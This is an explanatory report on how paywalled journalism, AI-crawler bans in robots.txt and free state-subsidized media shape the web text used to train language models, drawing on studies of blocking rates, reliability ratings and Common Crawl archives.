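# Paywalled journalism and subsidized propaganda in the web data that trains language models

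## Who pays for the text that language models learn from?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text. Developers train them on trillions of words, mostly copied from the public web, before teaching them to answer questions. This initial text, called training data or the pretraining corpus, includes news, government statements, advertising, encyclopedias, forum posts and much else. In the past few years, many news publishers have tried to keep AI companies from using their pages. Researchers have therefore asked whether material that governments and other sponsors pay to spread makes up a growing share of the text that remains available, and whether such a shift would change what chatbots tell people.

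Reporting costs money because someone has to read contracts, phone ministries and travel, but copying the finished article costs almost nothing. A newspaper that depends on subscriptions therefore needs a paywall to keep out people who have not paid. A government or company that wants to persuade people pays for the text itself and gives it away, because its aim is to reach readers.

Nathan J. Robinson, editor of the American left-wing magazine Current Affairs, summed up the argument in the title of his 2020 article, *The Truth Is Paywalled But The Lies Are Free*. He noted that the New York Times, the New Yorker and the Financial Times charged for access, while Breitbart, Fox News and InfoWars did not. His best example is from early in the pandemic. The Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank, offered a free article by Richard Epstein that played down the threat of the coronavirus,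 while the New Yorker interview in which Isaac Chotiner exposed the flaws in Epstein's argument required a subscription.

Robinson was writing about human readers and did not measure anything. His division of outlets into truth and lies also follows his politics. He dismisses free-market think tanks such as the Cato Institute as untrustworthy on every subject, which their readers would dispute. But his economic point does not depend on his political judgments, and he qualifies the slogan himself. He thinks the New York Times usually gets its facts right but misleads by emphasis, and he mentions a scholarly article, priced at $39.95, that he considered garbage.

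Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models*, a study that Nature published in 2026, carried the argument over to machines. Developers need text in enormous volume, and good text is expensive to collect, so they take what they can easily get. Traditional producers of high-quality material are making it harder to get, while governments have long handed out theirs for nothing. Censorship adds to the effect, since a state that fills the web with its own wording can also remove the wording of its critics. None of this requires a plan to influence AI. Waight and colleagues think the same logic applies to companies, interest groups and religious denominations, and they chose states because states have the most powerful media institutions. (They also report that the text does reach training data and does shift models' answers.)

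A person who runs into a paywall can subscribe, borrow a login or go to a library, but a crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) takes whatever the site sends and goes on to the next address.

### Sorting web text by payer

Subscribers pay for Ireland's four major quality newspapers, all of which have introduced paid models over the past decade. According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), only 17% of people across 20 countries pay for online news, with 10% in the United Kingdom and 40% in Norway. Advertisers pay for open news sites such as Fox News, license fees and taxes support public broadcasters such as the BBC, and donors fund Wikipedia. According to the Current Affairs essay, a trust funded the Guardian and a billionaire funded the Intercept, an American investigative site.

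Governments seeking influence pay for text published in other countries. *Independence Under Siege* (Dragomir and Jasin, 2025), a survey of state and public media worldwide, describes the Cambodian outlet Fresh News, which has reportedly received money from Chinese government sources. It regularly republishes material from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in English and Khmer. In Laos, Chinese support has covered up to 40% of the national television station's annual budget.

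Some sponsors hide the fact that they pay for content. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, the rulebook of a company that grades news sites, gives the example of a political campaign that owns a website and uses it to run negative stories about rival candidates without disclosing the connection. Marketers also pay for articles that look like journalism but are meant to sell something. Robinson names Shell and Cigna as suppliers of such "branded content". Many product reviews also contain links that earn the site a commission on each sale.

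Apart from the subscribers' newspapers, all of this is *subsidized text*, which is free to read because someone other than the reader (a state, a sponsor, an advertiser, a donor) pays to have it spread. British households pay for the BBC, but readers in Nairobi and web crawlers get it free. The term covers both the BBC and Fresh News, regardless of whether the text is true.

Robinson's slogan has obvious exceptions. Free text includes the BBC, Wikipedia, nonprofit newsrooms and dispatches from news agencies such as the Associated Press, which hundreds of open sites reprint. Paid text can also be poor, since a subscription may buy gossip, stock tips or the newsletter of a single commentator with no editor. Free reporting doesn't always drive out paid reporting, either. The Reuters Institute notes that more than 20% of people in Ireland now pay for online news, up 10 percentage points since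 2020, even though two free public broadcasters, the BBC and Ireland's RTÉ, are among the country's top five online news sources.

A corpus without a single paywalled article could still contain a great deal of careful reporting. The effect of losing paid text depends on which free text replaces it. If the replacement comes from public broadcasters and encyclopedias, models lose some depth, especially in local and investigative reporting. They lose more if it comes from ministries and marketers, because more of their training data is then propaganda and advertising.

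There is some reason to fear the second outcome. Dragomir and Jasin record that in 2025 Taiwan's parliament cut the budget of its public television network, PTS, by 25% and its international service, TaiwanPlus, by 50%. In the United States, funding freezes and management purges left most of the government's international broadcasters dormant. Where Asian and African governments cut funding for their own outlets, Chinese partnerships increasingly make up the difference. However, we can't tell from these budget changes how many pages each kind of outlet puts on the web, or how many of those pages end up in a training corpus.

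A site that is free to readers can still ban AI crawlers, and many do. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites ban at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

### From a news page to a model

If a regional newspaper publishes an article about its town's new water contract, the first program to download it may be CCBot, the crawler run by Common Crawl. Common Crawl is a nonprofit that keeps a public archive of web pages, which is used to build many training corpora. AI developers also run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

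A well-behaved crawler begins by reading robots.txt, a small text file at the root of the site in which the publisher states which crawlers may fetch which pages. The newspaper's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/
Crawl-delay: 30
```

Each block starts with the name of a crawler, followed by its rules. A single slash stands for the whole site, so GPTBot and CCBot may fetch nothing. The asterisk stands for every crawler that the file does not name. Those crawlers may read everything outside the subscribers' folder if they wait 30 seconds between requests.

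The robots.txt convention dates from 1994, and compliance is voluntary. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite earlier research that found the major AI crawlers generally obey these files, and another study that rated AI bots' compliance as only moderate. A publisher can also set its server to refuse any visitor that identifies itself as GPTBot, but a crawler can get around this by using another name. Publishers also have to know which crawlers to ban, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues counted 63 names of AI crawlers. Finally, robots.txt governs only future visits. If CCBot copied a newspaper's article last year, a ban added today does not remove the copy from Common Crawl's archive.

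If a crawler can access a newspaper's page, it stores the page as code, including menus, advertisements and cookie notices. The stored page may contain only a headline and two paragraphs if the newspaper's server enforces the paywall, but it contains the whole article if the server sends all the text and covers it with a pop-up.

The next step is text extraction, in which a program discards the code and menus and is meant to keep only the body of the article. The program may also remove the masthead and the byline. It may remove a line reading "sponsored content" too, unless it classifies that line as part of the story.

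Filters then typically identify the language, drop pages from blocklisted sites, and remove text that is too short, repetitive or garbled to be useful. These rules measure a text's form far better than its honesty, and professional state news agencies write clean prose. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state media articles that had passed the filters for FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training corpora of cleaned Common Crawl pages.

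The developer then removes duplicates, since a model trained on the same passage many times tends to memorize it. Developers vary in how thoroughly they do this. FineWeb removes copies within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online for years can enter the corpus again with each new crawl. Li and colleagues estimate that removing duplicates across the whole corpus would reduce their 118 million articles to 58 million. Incomplete removal favors publishers that keep their pages open and online, while a newspaper that moves old stories into a paid archive loses the repeat appearances.

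In the mixing stage, the developer combines web text with other material, such as computer code, books and licensed archives, and decides how much weight each source gets. Outsiders can inspect the recipe for open corpora like FineWeb but not for the leading commercial models, so researchers have to infer those models' training data from their outputs.

In pretraining, the model is given the water article up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the error a little smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The calculation doesn't take into account who published a sentence or who paid for it. Waight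 and colleagues compare the result to laundering, because the model retains the wording but loses the connection to its source.

After pretraining, developers tune the model on sample answers and on people's judgments of its replies. This teaches it to be helpful, to refuse some requests and to be careful on contested subjects. Tuning can hide a slant the model picked up in pretraining, but removing the slant is harder. Waight and colleagues point to recent work suggesting that developers cannot easily undo the influence of particular training texts without damaging the model.

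Text can also reach a model through retrieval. When someone asks a chatbot about the water contract, the system may search the web, fetch a few pages and give the model their text along with the question, without changing the model's weights. The chatbot can use and cite an article published an hour ago this way, whereas training data is months or years old and a model usually cannot identify where it learned something. If the newspaper deletes the article, the system can no longer retrieve it, but the deletion doesn't affect a model already trained on it.

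A newspaper can easily opt out of training but leave retrieval open. The sample robots.txt file does this, perhaps unintentionally, by banning GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI, without mentioning ChatGPT-User, the name under which OpenAI fetches pages at a user's request. Retrieval has a growing audience. In the Reuters Institute survey, 10% of people said they used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier.

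### How researchers grade state control

Counting state media in a corpus requires a definition, and definitions differ. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *State-controlled media* reserves the label "state media" for outlets that have lost their editorial freedom, which excludes the BBC and Canada's CBC. This report uses the broader definition, which includes any outlet that a state owns, funds or manages, and treats the degree of state control as a separate question.

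The main instrument for the second question is State Media Monitor, a database from the Media and Journalism Research Center, a think tank. Dragomir and Söderström (2021), in *The State of State Media*, set out its three tests:

- **Funding.** The state passes this test if direct support, meaning subsidies or state advertising, makes up at least half of the outlet's annual budget. License fees count as indirect support, so a broadcaster can live on a compulsory fee without being "predominantly state-funded".
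- **Ownership and governance.** Either a government body owns most of the outlet, or the government appoints most of its board, largely on political grounds.
- **Editorial control.** Journalists at the outlet cannot make editorial decisions independently.

Three yes-or-no tests give eight combinations, but the scale has seven levels because it groups together all privately owned outlets under state editorial control, whether or not the state also finances them. The examples below are Dragomir and Jasin's classifications for 2025.

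| Level, from most to least controlled | State funds at least half | State owns it or picks the board | State controls coverage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-controlled | yes | yes | yes | Sidwaya, Burkina Faso |
| Captured public or state-managed | no | yes | yes | Daryo.uz, Uzbekistan |
| Captured private | either | no | yes | Azam Media, Tanzania |
| Independent, state-funded and state-managed | yes | yes | no | Polish Television |
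| Independent, state-funded | yes | no | no | Teleradio-Moldova |
| Independent, state-managed | no | yes | no | NHK, Japan |
| Independent public | no | no | no | KBS, South Korea |

Of the 606 outlets in the 2025 edition, 512 (85%) fall into the top three levels, and only 19 are independent public media. The percentage counts a provincial broadcaster the same as the BBC, so it is a poor guide to how much text each side produces.

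The third test matters most, because it alone separates the controlled levels from the independent ones, but it is also the hardest to apply. Laws and annual reports can show who funds an outlet, but researchers usually rely on press reports, academic studies and interviews to learn whether an editor takes orders by telephone. Dragomir and Jasin draw on 363 interviews for 170 countries, about two per country, and analyze actual news coverage only in selected places. Captured private media are the most difficult to document, according to State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix*, because they are controlled through intermediaries. Its example is Hungary, where the government reportedly controlled nearly 500 outlets through a foundation while officially owning none.

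Labels also change quickly, which complicates the study of old web pages. In 2021 Dragomir and Söderström classed NHK as captured, and Sidwaya and the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, as independent. By 2025 NHK was classed as independent and the other two as controlled. Li and colleagues apply the 2025 labels to pages collected since 2013, so a Voice of America report from 2015 counts as controlled although its newsroom was independent at the time, a limitation they acknowledge. They also reduce the seven levels to two, "controlled" and "independent". They had to match outlets to web addresses themselves, using a language model for the first pass and people to check the results.

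A list of outlets also misses state text that appears elsewhere. Waight and colleagues therefore use the category *state-coordinated media*, meaning news that a government has scripted or selected, wherever it runs. In China, that includes commercial newspaper articles that reproduce a central government script. The researchers avoid the word "propaganda" because people often use it to attack media they dislike.

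### How reliability ratings work

A state can have power over an outlet that still reports some things accurately, such as football scores. To assess accuracy, researchers mostly use reliability ratings, which private organizations produce by reviewing news sites.

NewsGuard employs journalists who judge each site on nine pass-or-fail criteria, worth 100 points in total. A site earns the most points, 22, for not publishing false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level. It earns 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, 12.5 for correcting errors, 12.5 for separating news from opinion, and 10 for honest headlines. The remaining 25 points are for openness about ownership, advertising, editors and authors. NewsGuard rates sites that score below 60 as unreliable.

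A site that fails the two heaviest criteria and passes the other seven scores exactly 60, which rates it "Credible with Exceptions". A site that regularly publishes falsehoods will often fail the corrections criterion too, which would lower its score to 47.5. Still, passing the other criteria can offset a good deal of bad content. A site does not lose points for state ownership itself, although an outlet that uncritically repeats its government's false claims may fail the first criterion.

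Media Bias/Fact Check, whose ratings Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used to tell reputable sites from misinformation sites, works with penalties. As Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* explains, reviewers score a source from 0 (best) to 10 (worst) in four categories and take a weighted average: failed fact checks count for 40%, sourcing for 25%, transparency for 25% and one-sidedness for 10%. In its own worked example, a source with scores of 4, 6, 7 and 6 gets

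0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.10 × 6 = 5.45,

which falls in the "Mixed" range of 4.5 to 6.4. A review covers at least ten headlines and five full stories, and one primary editor has the final say.

The largest category depends heavily on whether fact-checkers have examined the source. The reviewers add misinformation they find themselves, but the record will tend to understate the failures of an outlet in a language that few fact-checkers read. The political scale is mainly American. The organization's separate "credibility" rating gives more points to sources near the political center, so a partisan outlet can get a lower rating without getting a fact wrong.

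InfluenceWatch, a conservative group's website, reports that critics on the American right accuse NewsGuard of favoring traditional newspapers over conservative outlets. NewsGuard denies it. The best evidence that the ratings don't just reflect one editor's taste comes from *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares six sets of expert ratings, finds that they generally correlate highly with one another, and combines them into a single list of 11,520 domains. This agreement makes it unlikely that a result depends on the choice of rater, but it can't rule out a bias that all the raters share.

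All these ratings apply to whole sites, but a training corpus consists of single pages. An Associated Press dispatch therefore gets a low score when it appears on a disreputable site, and a script from a government ministry gets a high one if a respected newspaper publishes it.

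## Which publishers shut out AI crawlers, and which do not?

Before August 2023, publishers that wanted to keep their articles from OpenAI had no crawler name to list in robots.txt. That month, OpenAI published the name GPTBot and explained how to refuse it. According to *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025), almost 125,000 websites had rules for GPTBot by the end of August and 578,000 by November.

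Most of the web still allows GPTBot. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the million most visited sites ban it entirely. The rate was only 4% among the shopping sites in that group, but 34.2% in a separate list of 3,668 news outlets. Within that list, the outlets with the best records for accuracy ban it most often.

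### Blocking and reliability

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared two groups of sites rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. The 3,369 reputable sites all had high marks for factual reporting and credibility, and none were far from the political center. The 710 misinformation sites had low marks and a label such as "conspiracy-pseudoscience". They downloaded each site's robots.txt from seven locations around the world, in case servers returned different files by country, and searched it for 63 AI crawler names. They counted a site as blocking if it banned at least one of those crawlers from every page.

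The resulting rates, 60.0% for reputable sites and 9.1% for misinformation sites, cover only sites that had a robots.txt file. About a quarter of the misinformation sites had none, which crawlers may treat as permission. Across all working sites, the rates are therefore about 58% and 7%. Archived copies of the files show that 23% of reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler in September 2023, a month after OpenAI named its crawler. Half did by January 2024, and nearly 60% by May 2025. Over the same twenty months, the rate for misinformation sites rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

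Because this design leaves out everything between the best outlets and the worst, it can't show whether bad sites are unusually open or good ones unusually closed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used ratings from the same organization but included the outlets in between. They found that 55.4% of outlets with high factual ratings ban GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those with mixed ratings and 3.7% of those with low ones. This suggests that good sites are unusually closed, since careless or partisan outlets ban the crawler at a rate much closer to that of outlets that fabricate stories.

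Bans in their data also vary with politics, appearing at 58.0% of neutral outlets, 19.6% of left-leaning ones and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. The difference between left and right almost disappears when they measure politics by audience. For about 15,200 websites of many kinds, they used an earlier dataset of whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared links to each site on Twitter. Among these sites, 18.5% of those with a balanced audience banned GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of strongly Democratic sites and 7.0% of strongly Republican ones. In September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, balanced and partisan sites had banned Common Crawl's CCBot at similarly low rates (2.6% and 3.0%), so the later gap between them looks like a reaction to generative AI.

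*Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026) has the largest sample, covering 9,611 news and media publishers. Among the highly factual outlets, 47% restrict at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% of the least factual. Zhu also compared how each publisher treats the same AI company's training and search crawlers. Highly factual outlets were 18 percentage points more likely to ban the training crawler than the search crawler, while the difference among the least factual was 4 points. Zhu interprets this to mean that better publishers are trying to keep the readers that AI search may send them while refusing to supply training text. If so, the shortage of good journalism should be worse in training data than in what chatbots fetch by live search.

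| Study | Outlets | What counts as blocking | Most factual | Least factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | 4,079 | Bans at least one of 63 AI crawlers | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 3,668 | Bans GPTBot | 55.4% | 3.7% |
| Zhu | 9,611 | Restricts at least one AI crawler | 47% | 8% |

The first two teams collected their files separately, but both relied on Media Bias/Fact Check and probably looked at many of the same sites. Their agreement is good evidence that they read the files correctly, but weaker evidence that the ratings are right.

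### The largest news sites

Most of the biggest English-language news sites now block AI crawlers. *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, by the digital PR company BuzzStream, checked almost 100 of the most visited news sites in Britain and the United States and found that 79% block at least one training crawler and 71% block at least one crawler that fetches pages for live answers. Tobitt (2026) reported these findings in January in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*. Two years earlier, 61 of 106 such sites blocked at least one AI crawler.

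Sites in that group ban CCBot most often (75%), followed by anthropic-ai (72%), ClaudeBot (69%) and GPTBot (62%), according to Search Engine Journal. A newspaper that bans CCBot withholds its future articles from every developer that builds on Common Crawl, including those that don't run their own crawler. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) describes anthropic-ai as an unofficial name that many sites ban as a precaution.

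Less prominent publishers are more divided. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a running count by the news industry's technical standards body, covers 504 publishers. About half ban no AI crawler, while a quarter ban more than 20. CCBot is again the most frequently banned (41.3%), followed by ByteDance's Bytespider (38.5%), GPTBot (38.1%) and ClaudeBot (37.5%). Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure, with 64% of newspaper sites banning an AI crawler by name. Zyte sells web-scraping services, so it has an interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the bans.

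Some publishers now use the file to refuse all crawlers except those they name. This also shuts out crawlers they don't yet know about, which a list of refused crawlers can't do. Dow Jones adopted this policy in May 2026 for the Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026). The Journal admits more than 60 bots, including search engines and three crawlers from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with the newspaper's parent company. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers now ban all bots by default.

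### How blocking changes the mix

Suppose low-reliability outlets produce a share *s* of all news text. Let *b*₁ be the fraction of their text that a crawler may not fetch, and *b*₂ the fraction of everyone else's. Their share of what the crawler may fetch is then

*s*(1 − *b*₁) / [*s*(1 − *b*₁) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*₂)].

For example, suppose low-reliability outlets publish 10% of the original text (*s* = 10%) and outlets block crawlers at Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's rates, 3.7% for low-reliability outlets and 55.4% for high-reliability ones. The low-reliability outlets then leave 0.10 × 0.963 = 0.0963 of the original text available, and the others leave 0.90 × 0.446 = 0.4014. The low-reliability share of the available text is 0.0963 / 0.4977, or about 19%, which is almost double the original share even though those outlets published nothing more.

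The starting figure of 10% is invented, but blocking multiplies the odds of drawing a low-reliability page by about 2.2 (0.963 / 0.446) whatever the starting share. An initial share of 1% rises to only 2.1%, and an initial share of 30% rises to 48%.

The calculation also assumes there are only two kinds of outlet, which exaggerates the result. If high-, mixed- and low-factual outlets supply 60%, 30% and 10% of the text, and each group blocks at its measured rate, the low group ends up with 15% of the remaining text instead of 19%. The mixed group grows from 30% to 43%, while the high group falls to 42%. On these numbers, mediocre outlets gain more of the share that careful newspapers lose than outright misinformation does.

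The blocking rates count outlets, but the formula uses fractions of text, so it also assumes that every outlet publishes the same amount. Longpre and colleagues measured text on the largest sites in C4, Google's cleaned version of Common Crawl. News sites there restricted 3% of their tokens in April 2023 and 45% a year later, according to the summary in *Web Data Increasingly Off Limits*. That is close to the rates for outlets, so the assumption is probably not far wrong for established news sites.

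Finally, the example assumes that crawlers obey robots.txt. The major ones generally do, but others do not. In *AI bots ignored our "do not enter" sign* (Nakashima, 2026), a newsroom in the San Francisco Bay Area describes bots that disregarded its robots.txt. Anthony Katsur of IAB Tech Lab, an advertising industry standards group, also told the meeting Tobitt covered that many publishers' files contain typing errors or faulty settings. If crawlers took half of the forbidden text anyway, the 19% would fall to 13%.

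Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also found some contrary evidence. Besides reading robots.txt, they requested each site's homepage under a neutral name and then under the name ClaudeBot, to see which servers refused the second request. Reputable sites and misinformation sites refused at almost the same rate (24.8% and 25.6%). If those refusals were the only barrier, the formula would leave the 10% almost unchanged. Reputable sites did refuse requests under the name anthropic-ai more often than misinformation sites did (18.0% against 10.2%).

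Hosting or security companies, rather than the sites' owners, may have decided to refuse crawlers at the misinformation sites. Of the 56 that refused both crawler names, only one also banned them in robots.txt, compared with 230 of 486 reputable sites. The refusals block crawlers whoever set them up, so a count of robots.txt files alone overstates how open these sites are.

All of this concerns only what crawlers are allowed to fetch. Newspapers that block crawlers can still enter a corpus through old archive copies and licenses, although Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did find that highly factual outlets' share of FineWeb had fallen.

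### Other explanations for the gap

Reputable sites may block AI crawlers more often because they are more popular. Popular sites of every kind block more often. Of the thousand most visited sites, 25.2% ban GPTBot, over twice the rate for the top million. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by comparing the traffic ranks of the reputable and misinformation sites that block, but the comparison included only 45 misinformation sites, too few to settle much. Their manual check of the most popular misinformation sites is more informative. Of the 14 that worked, 4 restricted AI crawlers, about three times the rate for misinformation sites generally. Popularity therefore probably matters, but this rate is still far below the 79% that BuzzStream found among leading news sites.

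Publishers with legal and technical staff also seem more likely to block AI crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 61.3% of reputable sites mention an AI crawler in robots.txt, compared with 12.3% of misinformation sites. Sites of either kind that mention a crawler usually ban it, so most of the gap comes from whether anyone at the site has dealt with the question. Newspaper groups also make one decision for many titles, so the thousands of sites that block crawlers reflect a smaller number of separate decisions. News Corp's default bans, for example, cover the Journal, The Times and The Sun in Britain, and several Australian papers.

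Blocking also became easier in July 2024, when Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, introduced a one-click tool against AI crawlers. Half of the reputable sites were already blocking six months earlier, so the tool can't have created the gap. Zhu finds that it changed what publishers block. When OpenAI named GPTBot, publishers blocked crawlers that collect training data but still allowed search crawlers. The one-click tool made it easy to block whole classes of crawler, and bans on search crawlers began to catch up with bans on training crawlers.

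In July 2025 Cloudflare (2025) began blocking AI crawlers by default. The default applies to new domains, according to Press Gazette's *Major UK and US publishers join forces to block AI scrapers*, and the Associated Press, Gannett and other large publishers backed it. It may also block crawlers from new junk sites whose owners never considered the question. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' archived files end two months before the change.

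A better test of the effort explanation may come soon. On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a few lines of robots.txt that would refuse AI training by every crawler at once (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). The companies have committed to supporting it by 2027, although it isn't yet an official standard and has no equivalent for search. The gap should narrow if low-rated sites stay open mainly because keeping a list of crawlers is tedious, but not if they stay open because they want the exposure.

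Blocking varies widely by country. In a factsheet from the Reuters Institute, Richard Fletcher examined the 15 most used online news sources in each of ten countries at the end of 2023. In the United States, 79% of them blocked OpenAI's crawlers, compared with only 20% in Mexico and Poland. By type of outlet, 57% of print publications, 48% of broadcasters and 31% of outlets that began online blocked them. These figures are old, and blocking has spread since. Media Bias/Fact Check concentrates on English-language sources, so the sixfold gaps may not hold in Polish or Spanish. Where good newspapers also allow crawlers, blocking does not shift the training data toward worse sources.

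None of these factors looks large enough to explain the whole gap alone. Together they could explain a good part of it, but the published breakdowns mostly cover them one at a time. Whether a newspaper blocks crawlers because it is accurate or because it has a lawyer hardly affects the supply of training text, though the reason matters more for predicting what happens next.

### Misinformation sites are not state media

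None of the three studies sorts outlets by who controls them. A misinformation list can include a health-fraud site run from someone's home, while a government ministry's news agency that publishes few errors may have a mixed rating or none. Publicly funded outlets may also block crawlers. The BBC bans all 11 crawlers in BuzzStream's count, as do the New York Times and the Daily Mail, while Fox News, Politico and The Independent ban none.

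A government that pays to have its views read has an obvious reason to let AI crawlers in, but that motive doesn't show that it does. The closest thing to a measurement is a 2026 blog post by a vendor, Thunderbit, which reported that 88% of German news sites, 80% of French ones and no Russian ones block an AI crawler. The sample was 7,248 popular sites of all kinds, so it can't include many Russian news sites, and the figures don't separate state outlets from private ones. They are therefore only weak evidence that Russian state media let crawlers in.

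### Why publishers block

Search engines also copy publishers' pages, but they send back readers, to whom publishers can show ads or sell subscriptions. A chatbot that answers a reader's question itself sends back far fewer. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs search strategy at the Telegraph, told BuzzStream that there is "almost no value exchange" with AI companies, which he said neither pay for the articles nor return traffic.

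Crawlers also cost money to serve. Deck cites an index by the analytics company Known Agents in which bots made about 34% of page views across more than 5,000 websites. About 29% of those bots were AI-related, so AI would account for roughly a tenth of all page views. The load can be a serious problem for a small publisher. Trusted Reviews, a British product-testing site, crashed in August 2025 on a day when AI bots requested its pages 1.6 million times, according to PPC Land's *UK publishers bill AI scrapers 500 per article using county courts*.

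Publishers also block crawlers to gain bargaining power. Katsur argues that no market for articles can form while AI companies get them free, and he has urged publishers to block together, if only for 72 hours. Nolly Evans of Dow Jones describes the company's default ban as a signal that AI companies must negotiate for access. Bargaining can lead publishers to admit some crawlers and block others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that Le Monde, Bild and the Washington Post admitted OpenAI's crawlers while refusing others, and Zyte found that 13 of 100 newspaper sites banned some AI crawlers and explicitly allowed others.

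These complaints are mostly about income from readers. A sponsor that pays to spread a message loses nothing when a chatbot repeats it without sending anyone to the sponsor's website.

Blocking AI crawlers may itself hurt publishers. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) studied 30 large news sites, 24 of which banned AI crawlers at different times. For sites that began blocking in a given week, they measured the change in visits since the week before the ban, then subtracted the change over the same period at sites that hadn't yet blocked or never did. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any shock that hit all publishers alike, provided visits to the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

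Visits fell by about 7% relative to the comparison sites within six weeks. Zhao and Berman repeated the estimate with three sources of traffic data to check whether the fall was only a loss of bot traffic. The table gives changes in the logarithm of weekly visits, which approximate percentage changes at this size.

| Traffic data | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −0.074 | −0.141 to −0.007 |
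| Semrush | −0.069 | −0.145 to 0.007 |
| Comscore, a panel of American households | −0.065 | −0.150 to 0.021 |

The three estimates agree closely, but only the first interval excludes zero. The estimate from Comscore's human panel best answers the objection about bots. Several checks support the result. The blocking sites had not been losing visitors faster beforehand, randomly chosen ban dates did not reproduce the decline, and 19 of the 24 sites changed nothing else in robots.txt at the time. However, the estimate is no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and publishers ranked 101 to 500 by traffic saw no drop.

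Zhao and Berman's explanation for the lost visits is less convincing than their estimate. They suggest that chatbots mention blocked publishers less often, so fewer people think of visiting them. But a ban on GPTBot cannot remove articles from a model that OpenAI has already trained, and six weeks is too short for a new model to replace it. Any quick effect would have to come mainly from chatbots' live search, which few people used in 2023, so a loss of 7% of all visits seems large. Some publishers in the study had already lifted their bans by May 2024, when the data for the estimate end. Google began placing AI-written answers above its search results that same month, so blocking today could reduce visits by more or less than the estimate.

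## Does paywalled journalism reach the models anyway?

A lot of paywalled journalism has reached training data because many paywalls hide articles from readers but not from crawlers. In November 2025, Alex Reisner of The Atlantic compared what the Common Crawl Foundation had told publishers with what its archives contained. He estimated that the archives held millions of articles from news organizations around the world, including The Economist, the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and The Atlantic itself. The technology blog Pixel Envy quotes his account of how the articles got there in *A Profile of Common Crawl*.

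### Paywalls that work only in a browser

Many newspapers send the whole article to everyone and rely on the reader's browser to hide it from people without a subscription. In simplified form, such a page looks like this:

```
<article id="story">
  <p>The council signed the water contract in March.</p>
  <p>Two of its members own shares in the supplier.</p>
</article>
<script>
  if (!visitor.subscribes) { hide("story"); }
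</script>
```

A browser loads the story, then a moment later runs the script at the bottom of the page, which covers the story. CCBot saves the page without running the script. Text extraction later removes the script, so the corpus contains the complete article and no sign that readers had to pay for it.

Publishers choose this design partly so that search engines can index the full text. Pixel Envy points out that publishers could build a harder paywall. A server could, for instance, send the full article to Google's crawler and a short extract to everyone else, but it would have to check more than the name a visitor gives, since any program can call itself Googlebot.

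Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, replied on the day the article appeared. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), he wrote that CCBot does not log in to websites, go "behind paywalls" or use any method to evade restrictions. Reisner had also written that CCBot does not log in, so the two agree about how the crawler works. They disagree about whether an article still counts as paywalled when the server sends it to anyone who requests it. The text is in the archive either way, though the distinction may matter in a copyright dispute.

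It is harder to say how much this adds to a training corpus. Common Crawl says the October 2026 edition of its archive alone holds 2.16 billion pages, so millions of articles are a small part of the whole. The supply of new articles is also shrinking, because three-quarters of the largest British and American news sites now ban CCBot.

### Copies made before the ban

A ban does not affect pages that CCBot has already saved. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu collected before 2024 came from sites that, by August 2025, banned Common Crawl from those pages. FineWeb-Edu is the subset of FineWeb that a scoring program rated as educational, and they used it because it records each page's address and collection date. They sampled 25,000 addresses from each release since 2015 and checked the current rules for each one. The 20% figure covers all kinds of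 sites, not just newspapers.

Anyone who trains on FineWeb-Edu today still gets that text, so blocking takes effect slowly and unevenly. A new model may learn from a newspaper's reports on the 2016 American election but from none of its reports on an election in 2026. If careful journalism is becoming scarcer in training data, models' knowledge of recent events should suffer first.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for a general decline in FineWeb and didn't find one. The share of its tokens that the scoring program rates as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. This is somewhat reassuring about textbook-like material, but the score doesn't measure whether a page contains original reporting.

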